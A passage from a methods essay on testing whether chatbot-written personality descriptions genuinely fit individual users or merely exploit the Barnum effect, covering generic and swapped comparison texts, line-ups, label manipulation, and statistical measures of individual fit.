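| Low validity | Estimates hardly differ between users, and ratings stay high however wrong they are | Estimates differ between users but don't follow the questionnaire, and only lucky guesses get high ratings |

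Forer's sketch is the extreme case of low validity and high ratings. Strangers who read it would have to give every student the same estimates, so there would be no correlation to calculate. A chatbot's descriptions would probably be a milder version. They might mention each user's job and hobbies but describe everyone as curious and warm. The strangers' estimates would then differ little between users and might correlate 0.1 with the questionnaire, while the average rating stayed above 4.

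Users can also give valid descriptions low ratings. The people in O'Dell's 1972 experiment preferred a generic profile to one based on their own answers. If a chatbot told disorganized users that they were disorganized, the correlation for conscientiousness might be 0.5, yet users might rate their descriptions lower the less conscientious they were. A developer who saw only the ratings might soften the descriptions, which would make them less valid.

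We should expect a chatbot that makes specific guesses without evidence to have low validity and low ratings. A few users would give it a 5 because a guess happened to be right, and many would give it a 1 or 2. Like Forer's sketch, its descriptions aren't based on information about the individual user, but users are much more likely to notice this when the guesses are specific.

A description can have high validity and high ratings without one explaining the other, because it may also contain platitudes that would have earned the same rating by themselves. The Tartu profiles, which had moderate validity and high ratings, could be an example. If so, users whose profiles were far from their questionnaire scores would have rated them about as highly as everyone else did.

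User ratings can still add information that a correlation with questionnaire scores misses. The Big Five leave out most of the specific details in a description, such as how someone plans a holiday, and users can tell whether these are right. Users can also object to wording that makes a correct trait score misleading. However, ratings and questionnaire answers both depend on how users see themselves, so a chatbot that repeated users' mistaken opinions of themselves could do well on both. Matšenas and colleagues tried to limit this by telling their scoring model to give more weight to what people did than to how they described themselves. A stronger check is to predict something other than self-image, as Wright and colleagues did with daily behaviour.

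## Choosing the comparison text

An average accuracy rating of 4.4 out of 5 can be interpreted only after similar readers have rated a comparison text under the same conditions, and the interpretation depends on which text is chosen. A chatbot's description could be rated more accurate than Forer's 1949 sketch just because its style is more modern, or more accurate than a description of somebody else just because it mentions the reader's job. Neither result would show that the chatbot had worked out anything about the reader's character.

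### Texts written for nobody in particular

The easiest control is to show readers Forer's own sketch and tell them it is the chatbot's description of them. Their ratings show how well a text can score without any information about the reader, and psychologists have used the sketch for so long that there are plenty of earlier ratings to compare with. But some readers will recognize it from a psychology class. Chatbots also tend to be more complimentary than the sketch, so if the chatbot's description scores half a point higher, the evaluator can't tell whether information about the reader or a friendlier tone made the difference.

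A generic description written by the same model removes most of these differences. The evaluator sends the usual request from a new account with memory turned off, so the model has only the request to work from. Any difference between this text and the description written for the user should come from the user's data.

The wording of the request affects how strong the comparison text is, though. A model with no data about a person may reply that it doesn't know them, or it may invent details, as models did in *The Personalization Mirage*. Asking for a description of a typical user might produce a dull paragraph that almost any other description would outscore. Asking for the description that as many people as possible would call accurate should produce a text that is much harder to outscore. That text is the better control because the evaluator wants to know how high a rating generic appeal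 alone can earn. It is also safer to generate a couple of dozen such texts and give each reader one at random, since any single text might be unusually good or bad.

Another useful comparison text is one the model writes when given only the user's age, country and occupation. If users rate a chatbot's descriptions as more accurate than the text written without data, but only as accurate as this one, the ratings don't show that the chatbot has added anything to what could be guessed from those three facts.

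### Swapped descriptions

A swapped description is one the chatbot wrote for a different user. If every description in a study is rated once by the user it was written for and once by another user, the two sets are identical in length, style, favourability and specificity, and differ only in who reads them. The own-text advantage, which is how much higher readers rate the description written for them, is therefore the most direct measure of whether a description fits one person better than another.

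It can give a very different result from a comparison against generic text. Suppose a chatbot writes ten statements about each user, seven that are each true of 80% of people and three that are each true of only 20%. It doesn't tailor the common statements to the user, but it has learned enough about each user to get two of the three unusual ones right. A generic description has ten statements that are each true of 80% of people.

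| Description | Common statements that are true | Unusual statements that are true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else's | 5.6 of 7 | 0.6 of 3 | 6.2 |
| The reader's own | 5.6 of 7 | 2.0 of 3 | 7.6 |
| Generic | 8.0 of 10 | none included | 8.0 |

This chatbot has real information about its users, but a reader who counts true statements will prefer the generic text. An evaluator who compared the chatbot's descriptions only with generic text would therefore dismiss the chatbot. If the evaluator used only swapped descriptions, the chatbot would get a good evaluation, but the evaluator wouldn't learn that users like generic text more.

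French and colleagues' horoscope experiment compared readers' own horoscopes with both Forer's text and other people's horoscopes. Readers preferred Forer's text to their own horoscopes, but this doesn't settle whether the horoscopes contained information about them, since people can prefer platitudes even to good profiles. Readers' own horoscopes did about as well as other people's, which is much stronger evidence that they didn't contain such information.

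Wyman and Vyse (2008), in *Science versus the stars*, used swapped descriptions to compare a Big Five questionnaire with astrology. Their 52 college students filled in the questionnaire and gave the date, time and place of their birth. Three weeks later, according to *Psychology vs Astrology* (Neuroskeptic, 2012), each student received four summaries: their own Big Five profile and horoscope, and those of another student picked at random. About 80% identified their own Big Five profile, and Vyse later wrote in a magazine column that 46% identified their own horoscope. Guessing would have given 50% for each.

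The students' accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds of summary, so much of the evidence separating the two methods came from asking students to choose between real and bogus texts. Many students still found astrology persuasive. When asked which of the four summaries fitted them best overall, 55% chose their real Big Five profile, 35% chose one of the horoscopes and 10% chose another student's Big Five profile.

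Currey's critique, also titled *Science versus the Stars*, appears on an astrology website and is plainly partisan. But Currey is right that the horoscopes contained 29 separate statements and the Big Five profiles only five dimensions, which may have made the horoscopes harder to judge. This weakens the comparison between the two methods. The result against the horoscopes still holds, because students chose between two horoscopes in the same format and couldn't identify their own.

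Currey also argues that people recognize a profile when it closely repeats the answers they gave. The same could happen with a chatbot. A user who has typed "I hate conflict" will probably recognize a description that says they avoid arguments, while a stranger who hasn't may not. The own-text advantage would be real, but it would come from repeating what the user typed rather than from insight into their personality. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to compare the description with what the user typed.

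People don't always recognize even their own answers. In *Computer assessment of personality*, participants rated other people's trait lists as highly as their own, though they had marked their own traits only three weeks earlier. If each of the 64 participants saw only one of the study's four kinds of text, about 16 people rated each kind, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Many of the lists may also have been nearly the same, since most people claim the same agreeable traits. Carlson's 1985 *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* tested whether people could recognize horoscopes that astrologers had written for them. Neuroskeptic notes that the participants couldn't reliably pick out their own personality test scores either.

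Other researchers have had more success with a harder task. In *Acceptance of Personality Questionnaire Feedback*, Fletcher (1996) asked 83 people to pick their own report out of four, and they did better than chance. Half believed a computer had interpreted their answers and half believed a human expert had, but the computer label did not make people more confident in the analysis.

One reason for such mixed results is that some people are alike. Neuroskeptic suggests that the 20% who failed to identify their Big Five profile may have been shown the profile of someone very similar as the alternative. A small own-text advantage can therefore mean that the chatbot's descriptions are generic or that its users have much in common. The evaluator can check how similar the users are by comparing their questionnaire scores.

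### Clinicians and computer-written reports

Psychologists met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when companies sold software that turned a patient's questionnaire answers into a written report. Clinicians often rated the reports as accurate, but critics suspected that much of the content would have suited any patient. Moreland (1991), in *Assessment of Validity in Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, quotes the psychologist Butcher's complaint that collecting these ratings was like a rookie policeman showing a witness a photograph of one suspect and asking whether this is the culprit, instead of arranging a line-up.

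Moreland and Onstad supplied the missing alternative by having eight clinicians rate 86 pairs of reports on patients who had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire used to assess psychological disorders. One report in each pair came from the patient's own scores and the other from similar but different scores. The clinicians believed that one report was "experimental" but didn't know which. The table gives the percentage of ratings in which clinicians called each section accurate.

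| Section of the report | Genuine report | Near-match report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the test answers | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| Behavioural stability | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% | 34 |
| Relationships | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% | 23 |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% | 31 |

On average, clinicians rated 60% of the sections in the wrong report as accurate. Vanity can't explain this, because the clinicians were reading about somebody else. The wrong report's scores were close to the correct ones, so some of the sections did fit, but base rates probably account for much of the rest.

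The two sections with the highest ratings also had the smallest gaps. A company that chose sections by the ratings of genuine reports would have kept the ones that distinguished least between patients.

Prince and Guastello (1990), in *The Barnum Effect in a Computerized Rorschach Interpretation System*, were more critical of software that interpreted patients' responses to inkblots. Four psychiatrists rated real and bogus reports on 12 of their outpatients. Prince and Guastello concluded that the software had only 5% discriminating power for any one patient, and that 60% of its statements merely described typical outpatients. The 5% figure is rough because there were only 12 patients, but a low figure is easy to believe when most of the statements fit typical outpatients.

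The gap in ratings between a genuine report and a bogus one depends heavily on how different the two are. Moreland describes a 1982 study by Green in which 32 graduate students answered a clinical questionnaire while pretending to be particular types of patient. They rated the resulting reports good or excellent more than three times as often as reports picked at random. Moreland objected that the students imitated textbook cases, which are rare in practice. Textbook cases presumably differ more from one another than real patients do, so the random reports were easier to reject than Moreland and Onstad's near-matches.

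Two other experiments with computer-written profiles are less useful for choosing a comparison text. O'Dell compared people's own profiles with generic ones, not with swapped ones. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1984 experiment by Baillargeon and Danis that tested the influence of a printout or handwriting, not whether genuine profiles were rated higher than bogus ones.

### Opposite profiles

The evaluator can also show readers a description that contradicts their questionnaire answers. If they rate it as highly as the real one, their ratings apparently don't depend on the description's content.

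*„Jūsų NEO išvada“ (2014)* tested a short summary sheet that people receive after a Big Five questionnaire. Of the 176 Lithuanian students who came back for their feedback, some got their real results. The others got reversed results, which marked a trait as high if the student had scored at or below average and as low if the student had scored above it. On a scale from 1 to 6, students rated the real summaries 5.04 on average and the reversed ones 4.31. The difference shows that the sheet contained information about the students. But because even the reversed summaries averaged 4.31, a chatbot with a similar average could be describing its users as the opposite of what they are.

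Some experiments have not found that people can tell their own profile from a reversed one, though the difference should be easy to spot. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1979 study in which Greene and colleagues gave American students their actual and reversed profiles. Final-year and graduate students could reliably pick their actual profile. Second-year students couldn't in the first experiment, which included only 17 of them, but could in a second. They were also better at recognizing their intellectual strengths and weaknesses than their personalities.

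Reversing a profile to make the comparison text can change how flattering it is as well as how accurate it is. The opposite of a calm, hard-working person is an anxious, careless one, so readers may reject the reversed text because it is insulting. For anxious, careless readers, the reversed text is more flattering than the accurate one, so the evaluator should report their ratings separately.

Comparing a description with its opposite also works better for trait scores than for chatbot prose. High extraversion is easily changed to low extraversion, but a fascination with medieval history has no clear opposite. At a minimum, users should rate their own description as more accurate than the opposite one, but a chatbot that passes this test may still say very little that is specific to each user.

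### Crossing the text with the label

In all of these comparisons, readers can believe that every text is about them. To find out how much that belief contributes, the evaluator has to vary the label as well. The full design has four groups of readers, who each rate one text under one label. These averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, are invented:

| Text | Labelled as personal | Labelled as true of people in general |
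|---|---|---|
| The reader's own description | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| A generic description | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The first column is closest to ordinary use, where people believe the chatbot is describing them. In that column, the chatbot's information about the reader raises the rating by 0.3 points. In the bottom row, only the label changes, and this changes the rating by 0.7 points. Snyder measured this label effect with his horoscopes.

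The label adds 0.9 points to the reader's own description, 0.2 more than it adds to the generic text. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the label depends on the text. Perhaps readers who think a text is about them search their memories harder for examples, and find more of them when it really is. The interaction can also run the other way. If the generic text already scores 4.1 on a scale that stops at 5, a better text has little room to score higher.

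The design keeps evaluators from overstating the effect of personalization. In this example, readers give the chatbot's text 4.4 and an honestly labelled generic text 3.4. An evaluator who compared only these two ratings would credit personalization with the full point, although 0.7 of it comes from telling readers that the text is personal, which a chatbot can do without personalizing anything.

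The label experiments in Dickson and Kelly's review used generic text, so they fill only the bottom row. Their results also vary too much for an evaluator to borrow a figure from one of them. In 1974, for example, Hinrichsen and Bradley tried the two labels after each of four tests. The personal label did slightly better after three tests and slightly worse after the other, but none of the differences were significant.

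The top right cell is the hardest to fill. Readers won't believe that a text describes people in general if it names their employer, so the evaluator has to remove such details. Two of the four cells also involve misleading people, so the evaluator has to explain the deception properly afterwards. Telling everyone that the text may or may not be about them avoids the deception, but it gives readers a doubt that ordinary chatbot users don't have.

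### Matching the texts

Swapped descriptions are matched as a set. Generic descriptions need more work, even when the same model writes them.

Length is the simplest property to match. Dickson and Kelly report that Sundberg noticed people tended to accept shorter sketches, which makes sense if each additional statement is another chance to be wrong. Iennarella (1981), in *Truthfulness of personality-descriptive statements and the Barnum effect*, concluded that statements untrue of both most people and the reader can reduce belief in the whole description, whereas true statements do little to increase it. Prince and Guastello found no significant effect of the number of statements in a report, but their sample of 12 patients is too small to settle the question. The evaluator should match the number of separate claims as well as the number of words, because one long sentence can contain four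 claims.

Style can matter more than accuracy. In a 1974 dissertation that Moreland describes, Chase had clinicians rate reports from three commercial services. The clinicians gave Behaviordyne's reports poor ratings, but those reports best matched separate ratings of the same patients by psychologists who knew their cases. The clinicians had complained about Behaviordyne's clumsy English and praised a competitor's writing. Chase used only three patients' questionnaires, so the study is weak evidence about which company was better, but it is a good reason not to compare a chatbot's fluent paragraphs with Forer's sketch, a typed list from 1949. An evaluator who wants to use the sketch can have the model rewrite it in its usual voice, but someone then has to check that the new version makes the same claims.

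To match favourability, the evaluator needs scores for how flattering each statement is. Farley-Icard had 120 people rate either how desirable the statements were or how true they were of the rater. Another 70 people rated either how desirable the statements were or how true they were of other people. Asking about other people is useful because readers may exaggerate their own virtues. Once the chatbot's statements have scores, the evaluator can choose generic ones with the same average. Matching the least flattering statement also helps, since one harsh remark can annoy the reader even if it barely changes the average.

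The evaluator can make the generic description sound as specific as the chatbot's text, but can't give it as many unusual claims. A generic description has to be true of most people, and unusual claims would turn it into a list of random guesses. Readers would reject it, and the chatbot would win too easily. "You have a few half-finished projects that you still mean to get back to" sounds more specific than "You sometimes leave things unfinished", and is probably true of nearly as many people. A chatbot that beats a generic text full of sentences like the first has passed a harder test than one that beats a vague text.

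### Details that give the owner away

Chatbots often mention users' jobs, projects and hobbies, which can ruin a comparison between own and swapped descriptions. A nurse who received ChatGPT's reply to Willison would know from the names of his software projects that it wasn't about her, even though the praise for being efficient and creative might fit her well. Willison would know from the same names that it was about him. Their ratings could differ by two points because of those names alone, not the claims about character.

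Iennarella's result suggests that an obviously wrong job would lower the ratings of everything else in the nurse's copy. Dickson and Kelly also mention earlier writers' suggestion that one or two stunningly accurate statements may lead people to accept the rest. This is harder to reconcile with Iennarella's finding that true statements do little to improve the overall verdict. Either effect alone would exaggerate the own-text advantage.

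One solution is to cut from each description anything that a stranger could learn from the user's CV or social media profile, and keep the claims about how the user thinks, feels and behaves. For example, "Your work on database tools shows patience" becomes "Your work shows patience." In languages where adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, the evaluator also has to either swap descriptions only between people of the same gender or rewrite the endings.

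People who don't know the users can then try to match the edited descriptions to the users' occupations. If they succeed, either the descriptions still contain clues or the chatbot has relied on stereotypes, such as calling every engineer analytical.

The alternative is to keep the details and swap descriptions only between users who share them, for example two nurses in their thirties who both have children and go running. The chatbot's text stays unchanged, and stereotypes about nurses can't favor either description. But suitable pairs are hard to find in a small study, and two people this alike may also have similar personalities.

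The evaluator can also measure how much personal details affect the ratings. One group reads a generic description that mentions each reader's job and main hobby, and another reads the same description without those details. The claims about character are identical, so any difference in the ratings comes from the details. If that difference is as large as the chatbot's advantage over generic text, readers may rate the chatbot's description higher only because they recognize facts about their own lives.

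### Two experiments with AI profiles

Researchers have begun to use some of these controls with AI-generated profiles, though for other purposes. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) studied whether an AI agent could write workplace messages the way a particular person would. They recruited 20 people from one organization. For each person, a model answered a standard questionnaire on communication style, using evidence it found in their workplace communications, such as meeting transcripts and group chats.

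Each participant then considered ten workplace scenarios, each with three unlabeled replies in random order. The model's prompt for the generic reply contained only the scenario and the message to answer. The prompt for the second reply also included a description of the participant's style based on their own questionnaire answers. The prompt for the third included a description based on the AI's profile, along with short excerpts of the evidence. Participants preferred the replies based on the AI's profile overall, but this varied substantially between people and scenarios.

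Shang and colleagues handled familiar details well. The scenarios mentioned participants' own teams and tools, but the model received the same scenario for all three replies, so participants had no reason to favour one merely because it named their team. The excerpts are more of a problem because only the third reply drew on them, and it may have picked up phrases or facts that the participant recognized. Participants had also reviewed their profile and its evidence before they rated the replies, which could have made the third reply easier to spot. A fourth reply based on a colleague's profile and excerpts would have helped to show whether the profile captured the participant's own style or just made the model write more like someone in their office.

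*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied people's values, or what they consider important in life. Twenty participants messaged a chatbot for a month, averaging about 159 exchanges each. In a two-hour interview, they then examined the AI's conclusions about them. In one part, the AI tried to answer questions about values as the participant would. It wrote several versions using different evidence and instructions, and participants judged them without knowing which was which. The AI also predicted their answers to a 57-item questionnaire. Its predictions agreed moderately with their real answers, but overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

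By the end, 13 of the 20 participants said they were convinced that AI can understand human values. They were judging AI in general, much as Forer's students were when he asked whether his questionnaire worked, and no comparison group spent two hours examining somebody else's results. The blind comparison is better evidence, because participants evidently weren't satisfied with just any plausible answer. They accepted the AI's imitations most readily when it matched both what they would say and how strongly they would say it, and they objected when it fell back on stock characters.

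Neither study shows how people would rate a description of their personality. Someone can recognize their own email style in a reply that doesn't describe their character, and can agree that they value independence without being independent.

### A minimum set of controls

An evaluator with limited money should first compare the chatbot's personalised descriptions with a generic one, written by the same model to appeal to as many people as possible and labelled as personal. If the personalised descriptions score no higher, their ratings aren't evidence of insight. The objection is that this test is too strict, because a chatbot that knows a lot about its users can still score lower than a well-written generic description.

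Swapping descriptions between users, with biographical details removed or matched, answers that objection. It tests whether the chatbot's text fits the person it describes better than it fits other people, even if people rate platitudes highly. However, readers of the edited descriptions no longer rate what users actually see, and the editing may make the text blander. A further group can rate the unedited descriptions of themselves to show how much the editing changes the ratings.

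The third control is the same generic description, labelled as true of people in general. Comparing its ratings with those of the first control shows how much of the rating comes from readers believing the text is about them personally. This control is also the easiest to leave out, because the other two comparisons each use the same label for both texts. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the chatbot has learned anything about its users could skip it and spend the money on more readers.

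## Turning ratings into a measure of individual fit

After swapping descriptions, the evaluator has ratings from both the people the texts were written for and strangers. A high rating may mean that the reader is generous, the text is likeable or the text really fits the reader. A simple statistical model separates these three explanations.

### The parts of a rating

Suppose reader i rates the description that the chatbot wrote for person j. The model of that rating is

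R_ij = m + a_i + b_j + d·[i = j] + e_ij

- **m** is the average rating that readers give to descriptions of other people.
- **a_i** is the reader's leniency, or how far above or below average this reader rates everything.
- **b_j** is the text's general appeal, or how far above or below average everyone rates it.
- **d** is the own-text advantage. The bracket after it equals 1 when readers rate their own description and 0 when they rate somebody else's.
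- **e_ij** is noise, which covers everything else, including a stranger's description that happens to suit the reader.

Leniency and appeal each average zero across the study. The model resembles Kenny's social relations model, which splits one person's impression of another into a group average and the effects of the perceiver, the person perceived and their pairing.

Leniency probably affects ratings in practice. Matšenas and colleagues found that participants who thought their questionnaire results were accurate also tended to think the chatbot's were, and that older participants were slightly more critical of both. Some of this could reflect real differences in accuracy, since both methods may have described the same people well, but some people also just give higher ratings.

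Ordinary user feedback isn't enough to estimate d, because everyone rates their own description. Leniency and appeal average out, leaving m + d. An average of 4.1 could mean that m is 3.8 and d is 0.3, that m is 4.1 and d is zero, or even that m is 4.3 and d is −0.2, with people rating their own descriptions lower than other people's. Collecting more ratings would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't separate m from d. In the experiments by Agudo and Matute, everyone received the same report, so d was zero by design, and the average rating was still 6.71 out of 9.

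If the same reader also rates somebody else's text, the evaluator can subtract one rating from the other:

R_ii − R_ij = d + (b_i − b_j) + (e_ii − e_ij)

Subtracting one of a reader's ratings from the other cancels the reader's leniency, which is in both. Averaging the differences over all readers also cancels the texts' appeal, provided that each text gets one rating from its owner and one from a stranger. The average difference is then an estimate of d.

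### An invented example and its sample size

In an invented example, readers rate their own description 4.1 out of 5 on average, a swapped description 3.8 and Forer's sketch 3.7. The own-text advantage is 4.1 − 3.8 = 0.3. The lead over Forer's sketch is 0.4, but it includes any difference in appeal between a chatbot's prose and a list of statements from 1949.

If the scale starts at 1, the chatbot's rating of 4.1 is 3.1 points above the minimum. Readers would have given 2.8 of those points to a description of somebody else.

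Whether a study can detect an advantage of 0.3 depends on how much the paired differences vary between readers. If their standard deviation is 1.0, the number of readers needed for an 80% chance of a significant result, at the usual two-sided 5% level, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.0² / 0.3² = 87

or about 90 after a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation. The required number rises quickly as the advantage shrinks.

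| True own-text advantage | Readers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 199 |
| 0.1 | 787 |

These figures assume that each reader rates both texts. If one group rated their own descriptions and a separate group rated swapped ones, differences in leniency between readers would no longer cancel out. With a standard deviation of 1.0 for single ratings, the evaluator would need about 350 readers to detect the same difference of 0.3. Readers who see both texts may guess what the study is about, so the evaluator should randomize the order and check whether the result holds for the first text each reader saw.

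Ratings near the top of the scale can hide part of the advantage. Suppose 40 out of 100 readers give both texts the top score of 5, and the other 60 rate their own text half a point higher on average. The measured advantage is 0.3, but some of the 40 might have rated their own text higher if the scale had allowed it. Forer's scale had this problem, since most of the students who gave his sketch the top score later rejected or doubted at least one of its statements. A scale from 0 to 100 leaves more room, and asking readers which text fits them better, and by how much, avoids this limit.

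### Line-ups

In a line-up test, readers see several descriptions and try to pick their own. With four descriptions, a reader who guesses has a 25% chance of being right. If 100 readers guess, the standard error of the percentage correct is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 4.3 points. If 40 of them choose correctly, the result is 15 points above chance, or about 3.5 standard errors. Guessing alone would produce a result at least that high in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

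That is strong evidence that some readers can recognize their description, though perhaps not many. If a share k of readers recognize theirs and the rest guess, the proportion who choose correctly is k + (1 − k)/4. Setting this to 0.40 gives k = 0.20, so about 20 of the 100 readers recognized their description and another 20 guessed correctly. In *Science versus the stars*, about 80% of students identified their Big Five profile from a choice of two, which by the same reasoning implies that about 60% recognized it.

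Adding texts to the line-up makes the test more sensitive. If 20% of readers recognize their own description and the rest guess, the score for 100 people would average two standard errors above chance with two texts and 3.5 with four. But four long descriptions are hard to keep in mind, and ten would be too many to compare.

Some texts appeal to everyone, usually because they are flattering. To keep this from biasing the result, the evaluator can divide users into groups of four and show everyone in a group the same four texts, one written about each member. If all four users choose the most flattering text, one is right and three are wrong, so the expected score without any recognition is still 25%.

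Line-ups with few participants are close to useless. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi, 2024), GPT-4 described how 23 middle-school pupils liked to learn, based on four choices that each pupil had made between paragraphs. The pupils then chose between their own profile and its opposite, and 14 picked their own, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.405). This is not much evidence against the profiles either, because even if 70% of such pupils would choose correctly, a study of 23 would reach significance only 44% of the time.

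The same experiment suggests that evaluators should run the line-up before anything else. Just before the line-up, 12 pupils had read science texts that GPT-4 had rewritten to suit their profile, and nine of them chose their own profile. The other 11 had read texts rewritten to suit the opposite profile, and only five chose their own. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the reading may have influenced the pupils' choices.

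A line-up doesn't measure how good a description is. A reader can pick the least bad of four poor texts, or recognize a text from one detail and think the rest is nonsense. A reader who finds all four perfectly accurate has to guess, and the evaluator can't tell this from the choice. Line-ups are therefore best used alongside ratings, which capture these differences.

### Fit to the average person and fit to the individual

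Ratings and line-ups both rely on readers' judgment of a whole text. An evaluator who has trait scores can do a more exact analysis. *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) separates how closely someone's trait profile resembles the average person's from what is distinctive about it. In research on how people perceive each other, this separation distinguishes normative accuracy (fit to the average person) from distinctive accuracy (fit to the ways someone differs from the average).

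*A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary man called Tim, whose traits are scored from 0 to 9. The first three rows below come from that paper, and the last three are invented descriptions of Tim, converted into trait scores.

| | Lazy | Self-assured | Friendly | Correlation with Tim's scores | Correlation with Tim's differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
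| Average person | 3 | 6 | 8 | | |
| Tim | 5 | 7 | 7 | | |
| Tim's difference from average | +2 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Generic description | 3 | 6 | 8 | 0.92 | none |
| Wrong description | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0.82 | −0.94 |
| Informed description | 4 | 8 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The generic description gives Tim the average person's scores and correlates 0.92 with his own. The wrong one makes him less lazy, less self-assured and friendlier than average, when he is the opposite in each case, and it still manages 0.82. Tim, like most people, is more friendly than lazy, and any description that gets this right will look accurate. The last column compares only the differences from average, and there the wrong description fails badly. (Three traits are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real analysis needs many more.)

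To apply this to a whole study, the evaluator can use the regression behind the social accuracy model, which researchers have used since 2010 to study first impressions. Strangers read the description of user t and estimate the user's score on each trait i. The regression predicts their estimate, Y_ti, from the average person's score, N_i, and the user's own questionnaire score, S_ti:

Y_ti = β₀ + β₁·N_i + β₂·(S_ti − N_i) + e_ti

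The slope β₁ measures normative accuracy, and β₂ measures distinctive accuracy. If everyone received Forer's sketch, β₁ could be as high as 1, but β₂ would be zero apart from noise, because the estimates would be the same for every user. A chatbot that learns something about each user should have a β₂ above zero.

Evaluators can compare a chatbot's ratings with those of people who have just met, who detect little of what makes someone different from average. In *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022) had 547 students meet one another in pairs for two or three minutes and then rate each other's personalities. The normative slope was 0.82 and the distinctive slope was 0.09. So if a student was one point above average on some trait, the other student's rating was only 0.09 points higher. A chatbot with months of conversations should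 do better than a stranger after three minutes.

Normative accuracy is hard to interpret because the average profile is also flattering. In *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of dating profiles, Jiwa, Elsaadawy and Carlson (2025) found that the average person's self-ratings correlated 0.94 with how desirable the traits were, and chose not to separate the two. Tissera and colleagues did separate them, by adding the desirability of each trait to the regression. Desirability then had a slope of 0.73 and the normative slope fell to 0.35, so much of what had looked like knowledge of the average person was a tendency to think well of people.

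Flattery also makes descriptions more alike. Borkenau and Leising report that people describe those they like in more similar terms than those they dislike, perhaps because there are fewer ways to be ideal than to fall short. A chatbot that describes every user favorably would therefore have trouble writing descriptions that distinguish one user from another.

### Averages that beat the model

Language models show the same pattern when they predict people's survey answers. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed four datasets in which a model predicted each person's answers from a profile of that person. They compared the predictions with a baseline that always predicts the average of other people's answers. The last column shows how much of the variation around those averages the model explained.

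| Dataset | Model's accuracy (out of 100) | Baseline's accuracy | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 studies with a shared pool of participants | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey of about 2,000 people | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline outperformed the models every time, much as a generic description can outscore a personal one. Yet the models' predictions did contain some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions in the first dataset to other participants 10,000 times, the 4.4% figure never exceeded 0.04%. This is the numerical equivalent of swapping descriptions. The reassignment test revealed individual information that the accuracy scores alone would have missed, but it didn't show how little there was.

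In the second dataset, people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and only 61% of the variation around the averages was stable. That is the most any predictor could have explained, and the model's 5.3% is still only about 9% of it. Distinctive accuracy is limited in the same way, since even a perfect description can't match questionnaire answers that change from month to month.

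*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) also reports high accuracy without much individual fit. In most cases, the models' guesses at people's answers to a ten-item questionnaire were within one point of the true answer more than 70% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was mostly below 0.10. On a five-point question, a program that always answered 3 would be within one point of everyone who chose 2, 3 or 4.

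### Scoring statements one at a time

Readers can also mark each statement in a description true or false. A simple count favours platitudes, so the evaluator should subtract each statement's base rate:

score = Σ (x_k − p_k)

Here x_k is 1 if the reader accepts statement k and 0 otherwise, and the base rate p_k is the share of people who would accept it. If the base rate is 80%, accepting the statement adds 0.2 and rejecting it subtracts 0.8. If the base rate is 20%, accepting it adds 0.8 and rejecting it subtracts 0.2.

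Subtracting base rates reverses the result of the earlier invented comparison, in which a chatbot got 7.6 of ten statements right and a generic text got 8.0. On average, 6.2 of the chatbot's statements would be true of a random person, so it scores 7.6 − 6.2 = 1.4. The generic text scores 8.0 − 8.0 = 0. A description of somebody else also scores 0 on average. To give more weight to correct statements about unusual traits, an evaluator can multiply each statement's difference by its information in bits.

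The subtraction makes wild guesses score zero on average. If we only added up the bits for every statement that the reader accepts, a chatbot could raise its score by making lots of wild guesses, because the occasional hit would raise the score a lot and misses wouldn't lower it.

Base rates from people who filled in an ordinary questionnaire will probably be too low, since readers accept more statements when they believe the text is about them. Even Forer's sketch would then get a positive score. The safest base rate is the share of swapped readers who accept the statement, because they read it under the same label. With only one or two swapped readers for each text, the rate for any single statement will be crude, but the errors average out over hundreds of statements.

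### Wording the question

Readers can answer "How well does this description fit you?" without considering whether the text would fit anybody else. Asking "Is this truer of you than of most people?" comes closer to what the evaluator wants to know, but people have also said yes to this about generic descriptions, so a yes doesn't prove insight. Evaluators therefore need to ask the same question about a generic control and measure how much more often readers say yes to their own description than to the control.

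Evaluators can do better still by asking readers separately how well the text fits them and how well it would fit most people of a similar age and background. They can then subtract the second answer from the first, and check the second against how such people actually respond. A reader who thinks 30% of people would accept a statement that 85% accept may be rating the text as distinctive only because of that mistake.

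Instructions may also matter. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, people watched videos of strangers, and some were told to form the most accurate impression they could. Borkenau and Leising report that those people's impressions had higher distinctive accuracy and were less like the average profile. Asking readers to be strict might sharpen their ratings of chatbot descriptions in the same way, though judging oneself is a different task, and ordinary users get no such instruction. Every text in the study has to come with the same instructions.

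### When the advantage is close to zero

Sometimes an evaluator wants to show that a chatbot's descriptions are *not* personal. As with the Tartu ratings, a non-significant difference can't establish this, so they need an equivalence test.

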